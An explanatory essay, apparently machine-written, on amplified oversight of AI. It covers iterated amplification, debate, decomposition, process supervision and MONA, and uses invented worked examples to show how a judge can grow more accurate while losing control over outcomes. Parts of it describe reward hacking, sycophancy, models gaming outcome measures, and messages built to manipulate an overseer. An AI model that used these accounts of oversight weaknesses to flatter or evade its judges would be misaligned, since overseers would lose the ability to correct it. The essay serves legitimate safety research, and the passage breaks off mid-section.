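# When better supervision leaves the judge with less control: checking amplified oversight of AI

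## What it means for a judge to control an outcome

Amplified oversight is a family of methods in which people use AI systems to help them judge the work of other AI systems. Developers train chat models partly on human judgement. People rate what a model produces, and training makes the model more likely to produce work like what they rated highly. This only works if people can tell good work from bad, and they often cannot when they have to check a legal contract of several thousand pages or a move by a Go program stronger than any human player. An AI assistant that points out a doubtful clause in the contract may make it possible for a person to judge it.

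Researchers first called the problem "scalable oversight", and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces two meanings of the phrase. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues meant making good use of limited human oversight. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues meant supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The newer name, "amplified oversight", comes from Google DeepMind. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) preferred "amplified" because "scalable" could also suggest covering many situations, while their work aimed at judging any single situation well. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, credit the term to that team and give the same reason.

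Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, want amplified oversight to produce feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of an AI system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. Practice is far behind this goal. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, no frontier laboratory has been documented using amplified oversight protocols in production.

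That goal concerns the quality of the feedback, which is separate from how much the feedback affects the outcome. A judge is the person or model whose verdict should decide whether an AI system's work is accepted or rewarded. With an AI helper, a judge can become more accurate while having less influence over the outcome.

### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever raises it. Most useful work, unlike a game, has no built-in score to use as the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes how to create one from human feedback. A user rates or compares examples of a system's behaviour, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The reward model then scores the system during training far more often than a person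 could, while the user keeps giving new ratings.

The judge therefore influences the trained system only indirectly, through a reward model that learns from the judge's verdicts and is then used to train the system. The system goes on to act on cases that nobody rated. If the reward model has learned the judge's errors or added its own, the system can earn reward without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

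### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wanted a training signal for tasks that no single person can perform or check, such as designing a city's transit system. Their proposal lets a person draw on copies of the very model in training. Call the person H and the model M (the paper itself writes X for the model). One round goes like this:

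1. H receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and writes a smaller question that would help.
2. A copy of M answers the smaller question. H reads the answer and asks another, for a fixed number of turns.
3. H combines what came back into an answer to the original question. H and the copies of M together form the amplified system.
4. Training adjusts M to produce the same final answer from the original question alone. This step is often called distillation.
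5. The improved M replaces the old copies, so H has better helpers and the pair can take on harder questions.

At the start, M answers at random, so it gives H no useful help. H can still answer some easy questions alone, and M learns to copy those answers. Once M can handle easy questions, H can break slightly harder ones into easy pieces for M to answer, and M learns to copy the combined answers too. As this repeats, H and M together can answer slightly harder questions than M alone, and M keeps learning from their answers. If all goes well, M ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would do.

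Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five toy problems. In one, M sees a shuffle σ of up to 64 items and has to work out where an item x lands after many repetitions. For twenty repetitions, the decomposition uses σ²⁰(x) = σ¹⁰(σ¹⁰(x)), which means finding where x lands after ten repetitions and then where that position lands after ten more. M learned all five problems with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on correct answers. It also needed far fewer outside examples, with 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the decomposition procedure, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments leave open whether people can break down real problems this way, because a hand-written program played H instead of a human.

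Two details of the procedure affect how much H controls. To save H's time, another model, H′, learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, and H′ and M together then generate M's training data. If H's judgment changes, the change affects M only after H′ has learned it. M also keeps none of the intermediate steps, and the method it uses after training will generally differ from the decomposition that produced its training data, so H can approve every step of the decomposition without having approved M's method.

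Most importantly, nothing outside the procedure defines a good answer. In the transit example, H has to weigh usefulness against cost and decide which risks are acceptable, and Christiano and colleagues describe the objective as implicit in how H coordinates the copies of M. They also expect a sophisticated M to take over some of the weighing and some of the choice of subquestions. That would extend the procedure's reach, but if H sets the goal through this weighing, H would also be handing over part of the goal.

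### Recursive reward modelling and debate

Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to reward. Leike and colleagues start by training an agent A₁ on user feedback in the ordinary way. A₁ then helps the user evaluate a more capable agent A₂, A₂ helps evaluate A₃, and so on. Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the development of the characters, and the user judges the book using their reports. With each level the user does a smaller share of the evaluating, and Leike and colleagues describe the feedback as "increasingly leveraged". They leave open whether errors at one level grow or shrink at the next.

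*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a form of debate in which two AI agents see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The proposal relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can settle. In a first test, two programs argued over which digit a hidden image showed, revealing six pixels between them to a judge program. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, and the honest side won 88.9% of the debates. The judge program was the same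 in both cases, so the improvement came from the debaters' choice of pixels. Irving and colleagues expected a model of the human judge to decide most debates, because human time is expensive. Once training ends, the agents can answer without debating.

### Supervision quality and judge control

Supervision quality is the chance that a verdict is right on the cases the judge sees:

quality = P(the verdict is right | the judge sees the case)

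Measuring it requires ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the judge, but doesn't require finding out what happened after the verdict.

Judge control is the difference in outcomes between two standards that the judge might apply, all else equal. Suppose a reviewer of contracts could either reject every clause that lets a supplier raise prices without notice, or accept such clauses. Run the whole system once under each standard, with the same contracts, the same AI helpers and the same training procedure, and compare the contracts that the system finally writes:

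control(s, s′) = the difference between Outcome(s) and Outcome(s′)

"Judge control" is a descriptive label, not an established term. "All else equal" fixes the starting conditions and the machinery, but not the effects of changing the standard. If a stricter standard produces a different reward model and so a different trained system, that difference counts. The size of the result also depends on which two standards are compared. Two standards that disagree on three contracts in a thousand will produce similar outcomes even for a judge with complete control, so a fair test uses standards that disagree often and reports how many of the changed verdicts led to changed outcomes. An experimenter can measure control without ground truth about which standard is better.

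In this example with invented numbers, a judge becomes more accurate but has less control over outcomes. The judge reviews 1,000 cases alone, is right on 80% of them, and every verdict takes effect. The developer then adds an AI helper and a faster pipeline. The judge still gives a verdict on all 1,000 cases and is now right on 95%, but only 20% of the verdicts take effect, and an automatic process decides the other cases.

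| Out of 1,000 cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 800 | 950 |
| Verdicts that take effect | 1,000 | 200 |
| Right verdicts that take effect | 800 | 190 |
| Wrong verdicts that take effect | 200 | 10 |
| Cases the automatic process settles | 0 | 800 |

The share of verdicts that are both right and effective falls from 80% to 19% (0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19), while a developer who tracks only accuracy sees a gain of fifteen points. The 19% assumes that the judge is equally accurate on effective and ineffective verdicts. If the 200 effective verdicts fall on the hardest cases, where the judge is right only 70% of the time, the figure drops to 14%. Control falls by more percentage points than in either case, from 100% to 20%. A new standard that reversed every verdict would once have reversed 1,000 outcomes and would now reverse 200.

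Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, suggest a similar calculation as a rough metric for supervision where nothing better exists. They multiply the coverage, detection and remediation rates, so a high detection rate cannot make up for a coverage rate near zero.

### The links between a verdict and an outcome

A change in the judge's standard has to pass through five links to have any effect: the selection of cases, the verdict itself, its combination with other signals, the training or action that follows, and the final outcome. If each link passed on 90% of the change, and the losses were independent, about 59% would get through all five (0.9⁵). If any link passed on none of it, the change would have no effect, regardless of the other four.

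Selection comes first because a judge can't apply a standard to material that never reaches them. If the AI helper flags forty clauses of a contract and the price clause is not among them, the reviewer's view of price clauses doesn't affect the outcome. Leike and colleagues point out that if dividing up an evaluation leaves out some aspect of the task, training may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction.

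The verdict must then reflect the judge's own standard. Shah and colleagues warn that a rater given a ready-made answer and a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Such a rater may be very accurate if the assistant is, but telling the rater to apply a different standard would have little effect on the verdicts, because they follow the assistant's standard.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become too flattering. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding the flattery in check. This could happen without the primary signal becoming any less accurate,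 because it only had to count for less when the signals were combined.

In the same episode, some testers judged the model correctly, but their verdict had no effect on its release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that they found the model slightly "off" beforehand, but the company launched it because tests with users had gone well.

When a judge's verdict is used to train a model instead of to make a decision, the outcome also depends on what the model learns from it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies students that learn from the labels of weaker supervisors. It proves, for linear learners and squared error, that the size of the supervisors' error does not determine the size of the student's. In the simplest setting, the student's error is the sum of a floor set by what the student cannot represent and the portion of the supervisors'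 error that it can represent and therefore copies. In two of the paper's cases, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The proof does not extend to the nonlinear fine-tuning that large language models undergo, but it does establish that the judge's accuracy cannot, in general, be used as a substitute for the trained model's accuracy.

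The last link is between the trained system and what it does in use. In situations that differ from those in training, the system may behave in ways the judge would never have endorsed. For that reason, Shah and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even if amplified oversight worked perfectly, it would not clearly be enough.

### When less control does no harm

None of this makes control good in itself. In the worked example, the judge gives 190 right and effective verdicts, and an automatic process settles the other 800 cases. If that process is right 90% of the time, the system gets 910 cases right, compared with 800 before. If it is right half the time, the system gets 590 right. The process must be right a little over 76% of the time for the system to match the earlier 800.

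A poor judge can do more damage with full control than with little. A judge who is right 40% of the time and decides all 1,000 cases produces 600 wrong outcomes. If that judge decides only 200 cases and a process that is right 90% of the time decides the rest, the number of wrong outcomes falls to 200. Human judges have systematic faults, and Shah and colleagues discuss a preference for longer answers regardless of quality and a tendency to endorse answers that match the rater's own beliefs. In the favourable case, Li and Cai's student does better than its supervisors because it doesn't learn some of their mistakes.

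Jain and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. On 1,918 fact-checking cases, the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when an AI rater decided the cases in which it was confident and people decided only the remaining 280, about 15% of the total.

Those results were measured against correct answers. The argument for keeping control is stronger where no such answers exist. For example, which risks a city should accept in its transit system depends partly on the judge's standard, so a process that ignores that standard cannot be more accurate than the judge in any ordinary sense. Control also lets the judge correct faults in the automatic process that nobody had measured. A judge whose verdicts decide one case in five can correct such a fault only in those cases.

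### Oversight, control and causal power

Manheim and Homewood offer the most developed published distinction between oversight and control, based on timing and level. They use "control" for technical or operational measures that act before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" for work that either belongs to policy and governance or happens after the fact. Control aims to prevent failures, whereas oversight often detects them, repairs them or creates incentives against future ones. Oversight that aims at prevention still needs control. If testers find a dangerous flaw before release, for example, someone must still act on the finding to prevent a failure.

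Their distinction sorts mechanisms into kinds, while judge control measures how much a mechanism does, and the two can disagree. A person who must approve each decision looks like control. Manheim and Homewood themselves warn that someone who merely approves a predetermined decision lends a "veneer of human oversight" to an automated process, and such a person has almost no judge control. An auditor who reads last month's logs counts as oversight, yet has a good deal of judge control if the audit decides what goes into the next training run. Their own example of a factory inspector can fall under either heading, depending on whether one draws the system's boundary around the inspector. Changing the inspector's standard and counting which products ship gives the same answer wherever the boundary lies. (Many AI safety researchers use "AI control" for something else again, the measures that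 limit the damage a model can do even if it works against its developers.)

Research on human overseers offers a closer match. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains causal power as the ability to influence the system in ways relevant to one's goals, and epistemic access as sufficient knowledge of the situation, the possible interventions and their consequences. Amplification mostly improves epistemic access, while judge control is closer to causal power. Because causal power is tied to one's goals, a change in the judge's standard should move outcomes in the direction the judge intends, not at random.

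The two conditions are separate in principle, but overseers may not experience them separately. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one, and they also felt less knowledgeable. A survey of how well overseers understand a system may therefore partly measure whether they can do anything about it.

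## Check whether anyone judges the whole task

Iterated amplification relies on decomposition, which means splitting a task into parts. This makes each verdict easier to get right, because a person can check one clause more carefully than a whole contract. But some faults exist only in the whole. Two clauses that are sound on their own may contradict each other, or the contract may lack a clause it needs. If every judge sees only one part, nobody can reject the result for such a fault.

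Suppose a hospital has £100 million to spend next year. An AI system drafts the budget and splits it by department so that people can check it. Five reviewers each receive one department's estimate, with its payroll and invoices, and decide whether the estimate is right.

| Department | True cost (£m) | Estimate (£m) | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 24 | 24 | Right |
| Surgery | 31 | 31 | Right |
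| Maternity | 14 | 14 | Right |
| Children's ward | 12 | 12 | Right |
| Radiology | 11 | 11 | Right |
| Pharmacy | 13 | Not in the split | None |
| **Total** | **105** | **92** | |

All five reviewers are right to approve. The system adds up the estimates and reports £8 million to spare, but the hospital will overspend by £5 million because the split left out the pharmacy.

Even if AI helpers raised each reviewer's accuracy from 90% to 99%, the pharmacy would still be missing. The reviewers can't report the omission in their verdicts, because each is asked only whether one estimate is right, and it is.

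A finance director who sees only the total can't catch the error either. Even if the director lowered the limit from £100 million to £95 million, they would still approve a budget of £92 million, although the true cost exceeds both limits. Whoever wrote the list of departments could change the outcome by adding one line, and so has most of the control over this budget. That writer may be a model, and may not treat the list as a judgement at all.

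### How much a judge should see

A reviewer who knows the hospital might still wonder where the drugs are. Whether that helps depends on how much the reviewer is allowed to read and say, and iterated amplification can work with very different limits on both.

A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who takes input in ordinary language, has perhaps fifteen minutes to a day for each question, and can read as much of the material as fits in that time. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and this limit applies to both the original question and the helpers' answers. The system can still handle longer material, because the overseer can pass it to other copies without looking at it.

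The limit is this severe because judges can be manipulated. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano uses "attack" for any series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. A clever but misleading argument might be enough. Adding more judges gives no protection, since ten copies of the same person would all fall for the same argument. Christiano hopes to break every question down until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. This requires k⁰ < kᴬ, where k⁰ is the complexity at which questions can't be broken down further and kᴬ is the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. A group that never shows any member something as complex as kᴬ would then be harder to attack than its members are.

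Christiano defines complexity by imagining a person who makes up questions at random. The complexity of a question Q is −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the chance that Q comes up. An everyday question scores low, and a message carefully designed to mislead scores high because it would almost never come up by accident. One person writing a question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about two million. Christiano suspects that a little deliberate searching would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as chance, which would make it feasible to test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain one. He feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and doesn't know where between the two it becomes unsafe.

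These figures are guesses about a careful, well-briefed person, but they give a sense of scale if we treat them as the number of different messages a judge may ever receive. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word phrases, so a judge in the safer range reads about two arbitrary words at a time. The figure of 10³⁰ falls between the number of seven-word and eight-word phrases.

The same calculation shows the drawback of this protection. On Christiano's measure, a subquestion is simpler than its parent if many different parents could have led to it. "When did it happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. If every question splits into 16 subquestions, no single parent may be more than 1/32 likely given the subquestion, so each subquestion has to drop about five bits of information about where it came from (log₂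 32 = 5). Christiano is sure that a better definition of complexity exists, so the exact figure matters little. But on this account the judge is safe partly because the judge can't tell what the whole task is, and therefore can't reject the result for failing at it.

### Knowledge that works only on whole tasks

People have skills they can use but can't explain. Christiano discusses Wei Dai's example of a translator who has learned from a great many French sentences and their English versions. The translator may be able to access this knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it. If the scheme cuts the sentence into pieces, much of the knowledge goes unused.

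The objection applies well beyond translation. People may also need to see a whole request in its context to work out what a client means, notice that the request is ambiguous and weigh what the client would mind. If so, judges who see only fragments would read requests too literally without realising it. They might also lose some of the corrigibility that the scheme is supposed to preserve. A corrigible system is honest with the people it works for, follows their instructions and helps them notice and correct its mistakes.

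Christiano accepts that abilities will be lost and proposes to break tasks down anyway. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries. After enough rounds, it may know no French and be able to recommend only a dictionary. He cares whether enough copies of this overseer, working together, could still become arbitrarily capable. If so, they could learn French again from dictionaries and human experts. But experts who read long messages can be manipulated, and they can't apply their expertise if they read only fragments. Christiano acknowledges that relying on outside knowledge means trading benefits against risks.

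The impoverished overseer would be good enough in the hospital example. A standing rule to compare the split with last year's accounts would make some judge ask short questions such as "Who buys the drugs?" and "Is pharmacy listed?" This works because someone could describe the fault in advance. But suppose an experienced director reads the full budget and feels that it is wrong for this town before being able to say why. The reason might be that it favours planned surgery over care for a growing number of elderly patients. No set of small questions covers that judgement until somebody puts it into words. The impoverished overseer can therefore apply any standard for the whole task that people write down as checks, but the director loses influence over anything they have not written down.

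A system can be bad even when every judge in it applies their standards perfectly. Christiano gives the example of a group that asks "What does the user want?" and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question looks harmless, but together they produce a system that optimises for its own picture of the user and may have no reason to let the user correct that picture. The fault lies in how the task was split. Christiano says that avoiding it requires not just good sense but an understanding of which kinds of optimisation cause the problem, and that understanding doesn't yet exist.

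### The book-summary experiment

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tried decomposition on a task that people are slow to judge. The labelers, who supplied the human feedback, needed over twelve hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than fifty times as long as one of the small tasks that replaced the whole task.

A fixed algorithm cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, summarised each passage. It then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary of the book remained, usually after three rounds. Labelers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and these comparisons were used to train a reward model. At every level, the labelers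 judged a summary only against the text it summarised. At the top level that text was other summaries, so labelers could approve a summary of a book without reading the book.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received too. On average, though, the model did much worse than people. Whole-book summaries were also rated significantly lower than any of the separate tasks that went into them. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, since errors from every level end up in the final summary.

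The labelers had no way to see some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also describe a love or resentment that builds up through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. A labeler would be right to approve every chapter summary that left such a detail out, but the summary of the whole book would then miss its main theme.

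The reward for a summary at one level did not pass to any other level. If a labeler rejected a summary near the top because it missed a clue, the passage summary that had dropped the clue kept its reward. The rejection could affect the lower levels only imprecisely, by changing the one model that wrote the summaries at every level. Wu and colleagues found that their best large model trained on the whole tree got worse at the lower levels while improving at the higher ones.

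Wu and colleagues found that training on whole books did only about as well as training on just the opening group of passages and the summary that combined them. The last large model they trained on whole books was noticeably worse than the one before, and they could not explain the drop or rule out a bug. Labelers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they had to work from were less coherent, which suggests that judging gets harder towards the top.

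Wu and colleagues wanted labelers to judge each summary against all of the book text it covered, using the lower-level summaries as aids and checking the original when needed. They put this off because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at once and because it would have made the labelers' task harder. Models can now read an entire novel at once, which removes the first obstacle, but a person still needs twelve hours to read one.

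Combining the parts is still difficult for newer systems. In *SwarmBench* (2026), ten language models each directed a team of other models, and a model judge scored how well they divided the work, delegated it and merged the results. On tasks that depended on merging, the merging scores dropped the most.

### Whether hard problems split well

All of this matters less if hard problems divide neatly into independent parts. Researchers disagree about whether they do.

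Sceptics point to the problems ordinary companies have when they divide work. A client who knows what they want and a lawyer who knows contract law will usually write a worse contract together than a client who is also a lawyer, even though both mean well and would gain from a better contract. Engineers on a ten-person project spend much of their time explaining their parts to each other, because the best fix for a faulty laser may be a change to the software. In a hierarchy, persuasive claims can also gain an advantage over correct ones without anyone intending it, because people are more likely to pass persuasive claims on to their superiors.

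Defenders reply that copies of one model would have no careers or departments to protect, and that developers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy. They add that the organisation could be far larger than any company. If each agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ members. Sceptics answer that organisations tend to get worse as they grow, and that even start-ups of about twenty people with a shared goal have trouble coordinating.

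The part of this dispute that bears most on judge control concerns credit assignment, which means working out which step deserves the praise or blame for a result. In companies, people distort the record in their own favour, and defenders argue that this makes companies poor evidence about AI systems. But honest workers often don't know which step went wrong either. A judge who rejects the final result and can't trace the fault has nothing specific to correct. (A similar difficulty arises in debate when an argument contains a flaw that nobody can locate.)

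*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a 2018 experiment in which the research organisation Ought had 103 programmers take ten-minute turns on mathematical programming problems. Each problem would have taken one programmer 20 to 90 minutes alone. Players inherited the notes and code of those before them. In 48 hours of total work, they solved four of the 40 problems they started. One participant recalled making the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

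On one problem, a chain of 41 players failed, probably in part because of a one-line bug that survived to the end. Every player could see all of the code, but ten minutes was too short to understand it well enough to judge the whole program. Goldhaber and Evans are cautious about drawing conclusions from the experiment because the players had no practice at relay, only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, and there was no rigorous comparison with people working alone.

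Language models have since done much better on suitable tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reduced a very long task to single steps, corrected errors at each step and discarded answers whose form suggested a mistake. This is strong evidence that decomposition works where each step can be checked on its own. But *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites earlier results on a planning task with a strict order of steps, where every way of dividing the work among several agents lowered performance by 39% to 70%. The sceptics are right about a task if even one essential part of it can't be split, so success on some tasks can't settle whether the hardest ones can be decomposed.

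Decomposition makes it easier to trace errors that occur in a particular step. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved a set of short arithmetic problems both in one go and in separate steps, and got every answer right both ways. Working in steps exposed all of the intermediate results, while working in one go exposed 37%, so a reviewer had much more to audit. In another of the paper's experiments, hidden errors spread further in longer chains, with the average measure of spread rising from 0.93 in chains of three stages to 4.67 in chains of seven. But an auditor of the hospital's budget would find all five estimates correct and would clear everyone involved.

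### What to check

A person, a fixed rule or a model may choose how to split the task, and each split favours some outcomes over others. Wu and colleagues found that when they randomly moved the points where a text was divided into passages, the same model produced significantly different summaries. A developer can run the same test on any system by keeping the judges and their standards fixed, changing the split and comparing the results. The developer can also remove a part on purpose, as in the pharmacy example, and see whether anyone reports it missing. These tests matter more when a model has taken over the splitting from a person.

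Some rules apply to a task as a whole and disappear when it is divided. *Global Coherence* (2026) considers a team of three agents that share a limit of 20 command runs. One agent plans, one runs commands and one checks the result. Each agent can act reasonably while the team breaks "a rule that belongs to no one". Developers should list such rules before splitting the task and make someone responsible for each one.

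A person who signs off a list of approved parts has not seen the whole task. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) says that the agent that merges the others' work "cannot detect conflicts it cannot see". The judge at the top needs the original request, the source material and enough time to use both.

Software can do part of this job. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a model translates what the user wants into formal rules and extracts small facts about what an AI agent did. A solver then checks whether the facts together satisfy the rules. This method improved on ordinary model judges by an average of 16.6% across three benchmarks. The solver can catch a bad combination of individually acceptable facts, but only if the rules cover it. If the model had left the pharmacy out of the rules, the budget would still have passed.

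**Does a rejection at the top change anything below?** Suppose the finance director sends the budget back because the total looks too low. If the system reruns the same split, the same five reviewers will approve the same five estimates, and the director will get £92 million again. A developer can test for this by rejecting a sample of finished results for a stated fault and letting the system try again. The developer should also rerun some tasks without rejecting the first result, because outputs vary by chance. Rejections have an effect if the fault disappears more often after them than after plain reruns. The developer should then check whether the system changed the split, the instructions or the lower-level answers, or only rewrote the final summary.

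## What approving each step does and does not control

The finance director could only reject a finished budget. A judge can also approve or reject each step of an AI system's work as the work proceeds. Someone who has to approve the list of departments before any estimates exist has a chance to ask about the pharmacy.

Outcome supervision rewards a system for its final result, while process supervision rewards it for the steps it takes to get there. In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun make two arguments for process supervision. In the short term, many important tasks, such as long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, offer no result to reward, but a person can still check the reasoning behind a thirty-year forecast today. In the long term, capable systems may learn to game whatever measure of results they are trained on, and Stuhlmüller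 and Byun think that building systems from steps people understand would help avoid this.

Both arguments hold only if the verdicts on each step shape what the system does. That depends on how accurate the verdicts are and on how training uses them.

### The experiments on mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on grade-school problems. They led to similar rates of wrong final answers, 23.5% for a model trained on final answers and 22.3% for one trained to imitate human-written solutions.

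The reasoning differed more. For each model, raters looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions with correct answers. The best model rewarded directly for final answers, without first imitating human solutions, had mistakes in 12.4% of these solutions, compared with 3.8% for a model rewarded step by step. But the raters often disagreed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if mistakes count only when both raters saw them, and rises to 22.8% if one rater was enough.

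A third model, which learned from a reward model instead of directly from final answers, complicates the comparison. Its rate of faulty reasoning was 5.5%. The reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions matched people's judgments of the steps better than they matched those labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the dataset.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) moved to harder problems and used about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Its reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution, so ten steps at 95% each give about 0.6 (0.95¹⁰). The solution it scored highest, out of many by a version of GPT-4, was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8%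 for a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. They did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

This experiment tested the quality of supervision. It used the step scores only to rank finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so it couldn't show what a model would learn to do to get high scores.

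A later theoretical result weakens the case that step labels are needed for efficient learning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from results is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, though these factors can still be large. The theorem concerns how much data learning takes, not what happens when the reward is wrong, so it does not affect the argument about control.

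The same work proves that a developer who can check final answers or play out the rest of a task can calculate a good reward for each step from the results. The reward measures how much the step improves the expected result compared with what the system would usually do. A system can therefore receive a reward at every step even if no judge has approved any step.

### How later rewards outbid a verdict

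Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards from a whole sequence of steps. David Lindner of Google DeepMind told Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that people now typically use "process supervision" to mean rewarding individual steps, with training still adding those rewards together. Later rewards can then outweigh the judge's verdict on a step.

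Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to improve its appointments. The system first writes a patient survey, which a judge scores from 0 to 1. It then reorganises the appointments, and patients' survey answers provide the second score. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Survey | Judge's mark | Later score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Easy to please | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

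The judge finds both surveys acceptable and rightly prefers the thorough one. Training on the sum of the two scores teaches the system to write the easy one, because it loses 0.2 at the start but gains 0.4 later. If the judge becomes stricter and lowers the easy survey's mark to 0.45, its sum is 1.35, which is still the higher of the two. The system's choice changes only if the mark falls below 0.4, and the judge can't work out that threshold without knowing how much the easy survey will inflate the later score.

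If training rewards the first step by the judge's mark alone, it favors the thorough survey, 0.8 to 0.6, and would do so even if the gap were slight. But suppose the survey is so long that the sickest patients give up halfway, which the judge did not foresee. The appointments then suit the healthy, but the survey's mark is still 0.8. Training will keep producing long surveys until somebody tells the judge what happened. If the later score had been lower because of this problem, training on the sum of the mark and the later score would have counted it against the survey.

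### Replacing future rewards with approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", that accepts the second risk to reduce the first. The idea is older and has caused some confusion. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* traces it to Paul Christiano and says its writer needed a 7,000-word comment thread to understand the idea.

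Write sᵢ for the situation at step i and aᵢ for the action that the agent takes there. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where r is the reward, E is an average over what might happen next, and γ is a discount, usually at or just below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. MONA favours the action that maximises

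rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula no longer includes a sum over later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the change by tracing causes. In ordinary training, an action affects later situations and, through them, later rewards. All those rewards count towards the objective, so the agent has an incentive to influence them. Under MONA, only the present reward and the approval count. An action that sets up a large reward ten steps later gets no credit for it unless the overseer expects a benefit and approves, so long-term effects can enter training only through the overseer's judgement.

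The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA does not address flattery, for example, because a single flattering reply can win approval by itself.

An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, and it can outperform the person who guides it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the total reward expected if an expert took over afterwards, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert from any starting point. At each step, the agent takes the best action assuming the expert will do the rest, which can't be worse than the expert's own action. If the expert is perfect, the agent is too. Both results concern measured reward, so they are reassuring only to the extent that the reward measures what people want.

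### What happened in the experiments

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents in three settings. In the main comparisons, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards also counted toward earlier steps.

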